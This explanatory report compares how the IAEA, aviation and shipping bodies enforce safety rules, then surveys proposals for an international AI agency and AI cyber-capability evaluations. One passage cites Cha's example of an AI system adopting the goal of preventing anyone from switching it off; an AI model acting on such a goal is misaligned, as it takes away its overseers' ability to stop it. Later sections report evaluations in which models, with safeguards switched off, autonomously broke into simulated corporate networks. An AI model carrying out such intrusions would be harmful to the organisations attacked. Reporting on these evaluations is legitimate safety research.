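The ninth and latest ceasefire took effect on 5 December, after the plant lost all outside power on 25 November. That loss forced the plant to rely on its emergency generators for the 28th time since February 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). This figure comes from the agency and is hard to reconcile with UN News' count of ten losses by June 2026. The generators had been running for ten days when crews completed crucial repairs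 to restore the supply, which Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports.

During that time the plant reported having enough diesel to last more than ten days. It had just received 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March, and Grossi was still asking both sides to allow monitored deliveries. The agency can arrange a pause in the fighting because neither government wants a radioactive release. It has had no comparable success in getting Russia to return the plant, which Russia wants to keep.

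The agency can therefore take only part of the credit for the absence of a nuclear accident. The last reactor stopped generating electricity in September 2022, and the fuel now gives off far less heat than it did then. If the generators failed, the staff would have much longer to restore cooling than the operators at Fukushima Daiichi had. The reactors there had been running at full power less than an hour before the tsunami arrived.

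## How aviation and shipping enforce safety rules across borders

Governments can enforce safety rules much more strongly on foreign aircraft and ships than on foreign reactors. The United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights, the EU can ban the airlines altogether, and port inspectors can hold a foreign ship until its owner repairs it. The international bodies that write the rules have no such powers, much like the IAEA.

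### How aviation rules take effect

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It works under the Chicago Convention of 1944, whose 19 technical annexes cover matters such as pilot licences, maintenance and accident investigation. ICAO manages over 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, and typically takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption. An IAEA Safety Requirements text takes at least 31.5 months to reach publication, but it is usually a whole book, whereas an ICAO amendment may change only a few paragraphs.

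ICAO's Council has 36 member states and adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 votes are enough. All 193 ICAO members then have at least three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority object. EU documents published by the Austrian Parliament and EU Monitor describe this procedure. According to Imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*, a majority has never objected. Amendments to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, need ratification, so a government that does nothing is in effect voting against them.

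A single state can still opt out of an ICAO standard. If it finds a standard impracticable, it must immediately notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, which is known as filing a difference. It does not need anyone's permission. (For recommended practices, states need not even do this, although ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* urges them to.)

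If a country opts out, others can refuse its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, because they only have to recognise those that meet the minimum standards. The country can still accept lower standards for domestic flights.

States do not always comply on time. In a paper for the ICAO Assembly, the Council was asked to find out why countries around the world struggle to meet the deadlines for certain standards.

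### Compulsory audits

Since 1999, ICAO has conducted mandatory audits of its members' aviation authorities. The auditors check eight elements: the law, the detailed regulations, the authority's organisation, its staff, its technical guidance, its licensing, its inspections, and how it resolves safety problems. Each country receives an Effective Implementation score, the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. If the auditors find an immediate risk, such as an authority that certifies airlines without checking them properly, ICAO can publish a warning to all other members.

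An IRRS mission reviews similar matters at a nuclear regulator, but only at the country's invitation and without a score, and the country can keep the report restricted. By contrast, ICAO's members agreed in 2006 that, from 2008, ICAO would publicly name any country that did not let it publish its audit results.

The United States probably had a lot to do with this. It began assessing foreign aviation authorities on its own in the early 1990s, and ICAO started a voluntary programme a few years later. Governments that expected American inspectors anyway had good reason to prefer a common audit.

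### What the United States and the EU do about poor oversight

The Chicago Convention lets each country decide whether to admit scheduled flights from abroad. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this power to pressure foreign authorities. As the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains, a small team of inspectors and a lawyer typically spends a week with the authority and checks the same eight elements as ICAO. A country that fails on any one of them goes into Category 2.

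Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US flights, under closer surveillance, but may not add new ones. They also cannot begin code-sharing, in which airlines sell seats on each other's flights. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* does, however, allow them to start a new service if they hire the aircraft and crew from an approved airline.

The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in 2015, partly because its aviation authority had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thailand returned to Category 1 in April 2025 after resolving 36 findings, as CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) reports. No airline was flying between Thailand and the United States at the time, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025). Thailand had few US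 flights to lose, which may help explain why it took nearly a decade to regain the rating.

Mexico has far more to lose from a downgrade. It spent more than two years in Category 2 from 2021, when its airlines could not expand their US routes, and the FAA assessed it again in 2026. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reports that Mexico has until December to fix 21 problems. It keeps Category 1 for now, and El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) expects a final decision in February 2027. To avoid a downgrade, Mexico is giving its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff, according to *FAA-Herabstufung* on the German site airliners.de. By contrast, the reviewers who worried about staffing at Japan's nuclear regulator in 2026 could only recommend a plan.

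The EU can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has certified. In June 2026 its list contained 154 airlines, of which 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Another 22 were Russian, and the EU had banned the other six individually. Before the EU decides, an airline may see the documents, comment in writing and make its case in person, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026).

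Airlines on the list may also lose customers on routes outside Europe. In an EU survey, 8 percent of respondents said they would still book a listed airline. But only 12 percent check the list before flying, so the real effect is probably smaller than that suggests.

### How Kyrgyzstan got off the EU list

In September 2006 European experts spent six days in Kyrgyzstan and found that its aviation authority could not enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main place of business elsewhere, which must have made them hard to supervise. In October the EU banned every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan. *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (Times of Central Asia, 2026) describes how the country got the ban lifted.

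Kyrgyzstan's aviation authority introduced new certification rules under a revised Air Code. Between December 2025 and February 2026 it reassessed every airline, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight. An EU team visited the authority and two of the airlines in March and made 23 observations. Kyrgyzstan had resolved 19 of them by the time the EU's air safety committee met in May.

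The EU lifted the ban in June 2026, although it still saw weaknesses in staff training, record-keeping and some maintenance checks. Kyrgyzstan has to keep reporting on its progress, and EU countries should prioritise inspecting its aircraft. The Commission can impose new restrictions.

An incentive that takes nearly twenty years to work is fairly weak. It may have become stronger once Kyrgyzstan had a definite use for European airspace. In March 2026 its state airport company signed an agreement to buy two Airbus aircraft, and it wants to start flights to Germany when they arrive in 2027.

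However, the ban kept poorly supervised airlines out of the EU from the start, whether or not Kyrgyzstan changed anything. It gave much less protection to people in Kyrgyzstan, where a Boeing 737 belonging to one of the banned airlines crashed near Bishkek in August 2008, killing more than 60 people.

### How shipping rules take effect

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, administers the main treaty on ship safety, the Safety of Life at Sea convention. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. The parties adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few governments got round to accepting them.

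Under the 1974 version, amendments to most of the treaty's technical rules no longer need the parties' express approval. Through a procedure called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A party that objects is not bound by the change.

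The tonnage rule gives a few countries with large ship registers a lot of influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, so they could block an amendment with only a little help from other countries.

Governments still have to explicitly accept changes to the treaty's main articles. They were apparently willing to let changes to the rules on fire doors and lifeboats bind them unless they objected, but not changes to their basic obligations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no technical annex that its parties could update in this way.

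### How ports inspect foreign ships

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is primarily responsible for its safety. Many owners choose a "flag of convenience", a country with which they have little other connection, for its low taxes or lighter rules on crews. Flag states also leave much of the inspection to private certifiers paid by the shipowners. Ports therefore have good reason to inspect ships themselves.

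European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), a regional agreement from 1982. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 60 percent of them and detained the ship in 688 (4.18 percent). A detained ship cannot leave until it is safe to sail, and usually earns its owner nothing in the meantime.

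Ports can also ban a ship from the whole region. They did so 19 times in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Of the 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 were for failing to go to the agreed repair yard, and one was for leaving port while under detention.

The detention rate was about 3 percent in 2019, so ships may have become less safe since then. The rate does not show how many of the world's ships are unsafe, because inspectors concentrate on those that look risky. Rates are also hard to compare across regions, because different ships visit each region's ports and some inspectors may be stricter than others. In 2025, rates ranged from 0.85 percent in the United States (US Coast Guard, *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted*, 2026) to about 9 percent in the Black Sea (IIMS, *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*).

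The Paris MoU also places flags on a white, grey or black list based on their record over three years. It compares each flag's detentions with a rate of 7 percent, allowing a margin for chance. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so 7 percent would be 401 detentions. The margin for that many inspections is about 32 (0.5 + 1.645 × √(401 × 0.93)), so a flag needs fewer than about 369 detentions to make the white list. Panama was below that threshold, with 338.

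| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag state that is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit can offer shipowners a commercial advantage, because its ships can qualify as low-risk and be inspected every two or three years instead of as often as every five or six months. This gives even flag-of-convenience states a reason to care about safety, and the three largest are all on the white list. But the standard is generous, since Panama is on the list even though its ships had a higher detention rate than average in 2025.

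### What inspectors and auditors miss

Port inspectors have little control over ships that avoid their ports. The Paris MoU is worried about substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without stopping, and international law generally lets foreign ships pass. Some of these ships fly false flags, so no government supervises them. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* describes similar problems with fraudulent registration and certificates extended beyond the legal limits.

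Private certifiers vary widely in reliability. Between 2023 and 2025, ports in the Paris region blamed the large certifier DNV for faults in 26 detentions, out of 18,350 inspections of ships it had certified. They blamed a group of mostly small certifiers for faults in 35 detentions, out of 342 inspections. Even a well-known certifier can let an unsafe ship sail. In November 1999, a surveyor from the Italian company RINA noted corrosion on the tanker *Erika* but postponed detailed measurements. The ship broke apart off Brittany a few weeks later and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil.

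A country's good score in an aviation safety audit does not guarantee that its regulator will act on a known fault. The United States scored well in ICAO's audits, and other countries largely relied on its regulator, the FAA, when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. After one crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed its flight-control software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash in March 2019 brought the total number of deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU soon followed, both before the FAA did. Countries used their power to refuse foreign aircraft even while the world's most influential aviation regulator still allowed the 737 MAX to fly, but only after the second crash.

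Some countries also stay on the EU's list for many years. Nepal has been on it since 2013. Its aviation authority both runs airports and regulates safety, and the government has still not split it despite years of international pressure. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima.

### Why nobody can refuse a power plant

An international flight or voyage has to enter another country's territory, and that country can refuse it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi used aviation to explain why some international organisations do well even when governments are sceptical of them. Even a government that values its sovereignty highly needs common rules for its airlines to fly abroad. Some proposals for AI would similarly deny unsafe developers access to markets.

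Countries can refuse entry to an unsafe aircraft or ship, but they cannot do this with a nuclear plant in a neighbouring country, even though they share the danger. They can at most refuse its electricity, as Lithuania did with power from Belarus's Astravets plant. This does not remove the danger as grounding an airliner does, because the reactor can keep running without foreign customers.

States could still borrow other parts of the aviation and shipping systems for nuclear safety, such as compulsory audits with published scores, or technical rules that take effect unless enough governments object. These measures are possible for reactors, but governments have less reason to agree to them. A country that rejects an aviation audit may lose flights, while one that rejects a nuclear review loses very little, as the failure of Yukiya Amano's plan for random reviews suggests.

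A reactor that travels is the exception. In the 1960s the American nuclear-powered cargo ship *Savannah* needed the consent of each foreign government whose ports it visited, so a government that doubted its safety could keep it out. Floating power plants could need the same consent if their owners want to move them between countries.

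## Proposals to give AI an agency like the IAEA

Since 2023, AI executives, scholars and the UN Secretary-General have called for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but they want to copy different parts of it. Some want common safety standards, or experts who review how well countries and companies meet them. Others want inspectors with a right of entry, like those who check that uranium stays out of weapons. A few want a bargain like the one behind those inspections, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and expected help with peaceful nuclear technology in return.

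### OpenAI's proposal

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a blog post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought that AI systems might outperform human experts in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for them. The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how companies release their models. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*, it would focus on threats to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

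The founders wrote of "safety standards", but the powers they described belong to safeguards inspectors and national regulators, not to the IAEA's safety staff. Altman apparently had both inspectors and regulators in mind, since he also suggested an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

### Cha's proposal for common safety rules

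*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) is the paper that draws most directly on the IAEA's safety work. Cha calls for common safety norms that would reduce the differences between national rules and that governments, companies and others would keep updating. The IAEA's committees similarly maintain common safety standards for reactors.

Cha is particularly concerned about the intermediate goals that an AI system sets itself while working on a task. For example, a system told to keep a website running might adopt the goal of preventing anyone from switching the system off. Cha wants rules to keep such goals in line with what people intended.

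Cha does not think the nuclear rules would transfer directly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Cha's paper for two important differences: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and private companies lead software development. Cha's norms would need national AI regulators to enforce them, just as nuclear standards need national nuclear regulators.

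### Belfield's four institutions

A much more detailed plan comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which reached a wider audience in 2025. It has four parts:

1. Governments would require companies to report very large training runs, the computations that produce a new model. Later they might require a risk assessment or even approval in advance.
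2. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its rules.
4. The United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

The third part is meant to make the second work by giving countries that want advanced chips a reason to accept the agency's checks. Only a few companies can supply those chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

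The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and Belfield thought a training run 10,000 times larger would be possible by 2030. Such a run would use about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, so it would be hard to hide. Belfield admits that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

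The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test models and share their methods, and governments would agree on risk thresholds at summits. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their published promises, and only later audit data centres. Belfield compares this to the IAEA's safeguards, which at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

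In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a rival organisation modelled on aviation and shipping. It would certify whole countries, as the US aviation authority does when it rates foreign regulators, whereas Belfield's would monitor individual companies and data centres.

### Guterres's proposal of November 2026

Calls for international control of AI grew more frequent in 2026. In September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now govern AI too.

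At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help putting these into practice. He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

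In 2023 Guterres favoured an agency like the IAEA. His new list does not mention an agency, but most of it resembles the IAEA's safety work, including its standards, incident database and technical assistance. Independent oversight is the exception. If Guterres wants outsiders to test a company's models whether or not its government agrees, he is asking for much more than the random reactor reviews that states turned down in 2011.

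Participants at the summit also proposed regional pools of AI processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. Whoever ran such a pool could require its users to follow safety standards, as the IAEA does with the projects it assists. But that requirement would hardly affect the companies that train the most capable models, because they have far more computing power of their own.

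### Confusing safety with safeguards

Several proposals confuse the IAEA's safeguards with its safety standards. Belfield calls shared methods of testing AI models "highly similar to IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but the IAEA has no such safeguards. Belfield also writes that the agency monitors the safety of power plants to ensure that companies and states comply. The agency does this only for the few projects it assists.

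The same confusion appears in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a system centred on the United Nations. The conference is Chinese-led, and the paper's contributors came from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and from Chinese and European universities. They credit the IAEA with "rigorous inspections" in nuclear safety and cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors check for missing nuclear material rather than unsafe reactors.

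| Proposal | What it would do | Nearest part of the nuclear system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders | Inspect the most capable systems and limit their release | Safeguards, plus the powers of a national regulator |
| Cha | Set common safety norms | Safety standards |
| Belfield, AI agency | Set standards, monitor companies and share benefits | Safety standards, safeguards and technical assistance |
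| Belfield, chip agreement | Let only countries with certified rules import advanced chips | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls |
| World Internet Conference | Create credible compliance checks and emergency arrangements | Safeguards and the accident treaties |
| Guterres in 2026 | Agree on standards, testing, transparency and oversight | Safety standards, review missions and incident reports |

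The mix-up wrongly suggests that governments have already accepted an international agency that writes and enforces detailed safety rules. Safeguards inspectors have the narrow task of accounting for nuclear material, and governments have reserved for their own regulators the much broader judgement of whether a reactor is safe.

An AI agency could have a similarly narrow task, such as checking that nobody is secretly doing a large training run. Belfield's proposed data centre audits would do this. They would show that a company had declared its model, but not that the model was safe.

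### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by the problem they address:

| Problem | Nuclear examples | Typical lessons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | Scientists' attempts at secrecy, early plans for international control | Bold plans can get a hearing for a few years, but secrecy has limited success |
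| Rivalry between powers | Deterrence, the arms race, control of nuclear materials | Governments could restrict chips or deter each other from seeking dominance |
| International institutions | The IAEA, arms control treaties | No existing body is a suitable template, but parts of several could be useful |
| Safety rules within a country | The US nuclear regulator | AI regulators can adapt methods that already work |

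The IAEA's safety standards fall between the last two rows because research on international institutions mostly covers inspection and verification, while research on safety mostly covers national regulators. Cha seems to be one of the few to study the international safety rules themselves, so they have received less attention than the number of studies of the nuclear model suggests.

Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and how fast AI develops. Hatz finds the work on national safety rules, by contrast, "quite optimistic". One proposal in that work is to copy nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant operator responsible for accident damage and requires it to carry insurance.

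Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the differences can make the comparison useful, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little support to proposals for an AI agency like the IAEA, which depend on the two fields being alike in the ways that make the IAEA work.

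### What the sceptics say

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by the British think tank Chatham House, makes the best-known case against the idea. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software that people can copy and that has thousands of ordinary uses. Afina and Lewis conclude that safeguards and verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

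Belfield answers that only the finished model is intangible, because training it takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. This argument applies better to training than to what happens afterwards. As Hatz notes, even researchers who favour controlling chips admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They also admit that the controls lose much of their value once anyone can download a trained model. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because it is hard to control how the technology spreads.

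Afina and Lewis do not oppose safety standards, however, and some of the alternatives they prefer are similar. They suggest releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, as the US regulator does with medicines. They also recommend as a model the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members regularly revise common rules for radio. Such a body would have much in common with the IAEA's safety committees.

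The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, is not keen on an AI equivalent either. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of "what some call AI governance". He said that what goes on in Russia, China and the United States is too complex for anyone to lump together and pretend to govern. He prefers a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wants to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, "just as we work with Rosatom". He also thinks that a human must make the final decision.

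RIA Novosti's headline was that Grossi opposed global control of AI, but his alternative sounds a lot like the safety side of the IAEA, which sets common criteria and leaves control to governments. Rosatom is a discouraging example, though, because the Russian management at Zaporizhzhia defied Ukraine's regulator. As a candidate for UN Secretary-General, Grossi also had good reason not to propose controls on Russia, China or the United States, since each can veto a candidate.

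### Do governments need to agree on the danger first?

A common political objection, which Hatz found in several studies, is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about the danger of AI. If the objection is right, an AI agency would have to wait for a broad consensus or a disaster.

Governments were slow to agree on how to control nuclear technology. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The IAEA was not founded until 1957, and it published safety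 standards for decades before governments agreed on a treaty on reactor safety.

Governments have also moved closer together on AI. At the first AI safety summit in 2023, countries recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm", as Wasil, who is doubtful about the IAEA model, notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Belfield expects tests of new models to settle some of the remaining doubts, because they can show whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers.

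Governments that share a fear of AI can still disagree about what to do. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* points out that no international organisation or standards body has produced a shared formal definition of AI safety. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that a broad new agency would struggle with its members' competing priorities and political values, and recommends giving specific tasks to existing UN agencies instead. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the industry is also divided, as executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

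The objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory inspections or limits on chips than against voluntary standards. A country can help write a standard without trusting its rivals, because it can still ignore the result. Belfield's chip agreement and US-led project would require China to accept a system that its main rival largely controls, which is close to what the Soviet Union refused in 1946. Belfield plans for agreements with adversaries, but only as the last stage of the project.

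### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agency like the IAEA exists for AI, and none of the main initiatives under way would create one with a right to inspect. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was never intended to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

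On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised mechanisms for shutting models down, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement.

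Two weeks later Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a country's market. This would bring the Paris Call closer to the aviation system, in which countries can turn away unsafe foreign airlines. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants a similar power for small states. Under her proposal, a foreign company could sell its models in a country only if the government could cut them off in an emergency.

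Guterres wants his framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The deadline is ambitious, since the IAEA took more than three and a half years to set up. Negotiators on AI could move faster if they had an existing text to work from, as negotiators did for the two accident treaties after Chernobyl.

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris Call that Britain wanted to take AI norms to the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the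 sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, which the Paris Call lacked at its launch. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so either country could block the compact, or sign it and do little.

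## Whether AI safety standards could be written the same way

The IAEA divides its safety standards into principles, requirements and guides, a structure that would suit AI well. Its drafting procedure would be far too slow for AI guides, and AI has no measure equivalent to radiation dose for setting limits. States could adapt most of the rest, including the scientific committees whose work the standards draw on and the practice of having national regulators draft them.

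### One AI rule in three tiers

AI safety standards could use the IAEA's tiers almost unchanged. The tiers let details change while the principles stay the same. The IAEA has kept the ten principles its Board approved in 2006 but has revised many of the texts below them. AI needs this separation more than nuclear power does, because details about AI go out of date in months.

The table applies the tiers to serious cyber misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network. The wording is invented, but the test in the guide is real and dates from April 2026.

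| Tier | Sample text | What would make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers must keep the risk that people use their models for serious cyberattacks as low as reasonably achievable | A change in how much risk society accepts |
| Requirement | Before release, the developer shall determine whether the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. If the developer cannot rule this out, several independent safeguards shall keep unauthorised people from using that ability | A change in what counts as well defended |
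| Guide | The developer should run the model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack and treat it as dangerous if it succeeds once | A model that passes easily, or a better test |

The principle could last for decades and the requirement could probably last for several years, but the guide would have been out of date by the end of 2026.

A threshold that OpenAI wrote for its own models supports this guess about the middle tier. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. This wording goes back to at least April 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI could still apply it to a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and decided that it could not rule out the Critical level. As with goal-setting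 rules for reactors, the disadvantage is that somebody has to judge whether the description fits, and in this case the developer judged its own product.

Guides go out of date faster. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak et al., November 2024) set out how a developer could argue that its model is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Developers of weaker models can still use that argument, but it no longer works for the most capable models, whose developers have to show that their safeguards hold. A guide that had recommended this template for every model would now need rewriting, though the idea of a safety case still applies.

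### What a threshold from April was worth by December

The IAEA needs at least 28 months to produce a guide, and AI models can improve a lot in much less time. In less than eight months of 2026, they went from occasionally beating the small test network of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to beating its hardest network every time.

These networks are cyber ranges, which are simulated for practising attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts but failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI warned that undefended networks would soon be too easy to be useful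 for comparing the best models.

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The head of AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could get the models to do the same.

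Suppose a regulator had written a threshold into a guide that April, requiring strong safeguards for any model that completed The Last Ones. The guide would still have covered the models that mattered in December, since a model that can break into Zero Energy can presumably break into the smaller network too. But it would have treated a model that sometimes breaks into a weak network the same as one that always breaks into a strong network. It would also have covered more and more models as weaker and cheaper ones caught up.

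A threshold set at a task no model could yet do would have been worse. A guide that exempted every model unable to complete the Cooling Tower cyber range would have exempted Mythos Preview in April, but a later version of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A rule therefore has to cover new versions of a model as well as new models.

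AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over 28 months, the length of tasks would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 62-fold at the faster one. AISI does not treat its trend as a forecast, and neither figure is reliable that far ahead, but the drafters of a guide would not have known which of the two to plan for. At the faster rate, tasks would become nearly 80 percent longer during the 120-day consultation alone.

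The shorter procedure that the Commission on Safety Standards now supports would still take about 22 months to produce a guide. States writing AI standards could perhaps use something like it for principles and requirements, with interim rules until those are ready. For guides, they would have to let a technical body change the tests without consulting every government each time, and perhaps give each guide an expiry date. The IAEA already leaves guides to the Director General, and this would go further in the same direction.

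### What AI tests can and cannot measure

Dose limits work because every country can measure radiation in the same unit, but AI has no common unit of danger. On the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. The security firm Irregular tested the same two models on 226 challenges based on real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and Astra 86 (38 percent). Both tests show a large improvement, but they differ widely on how capable Astra appears, and a regulator could not convert one result into the other.

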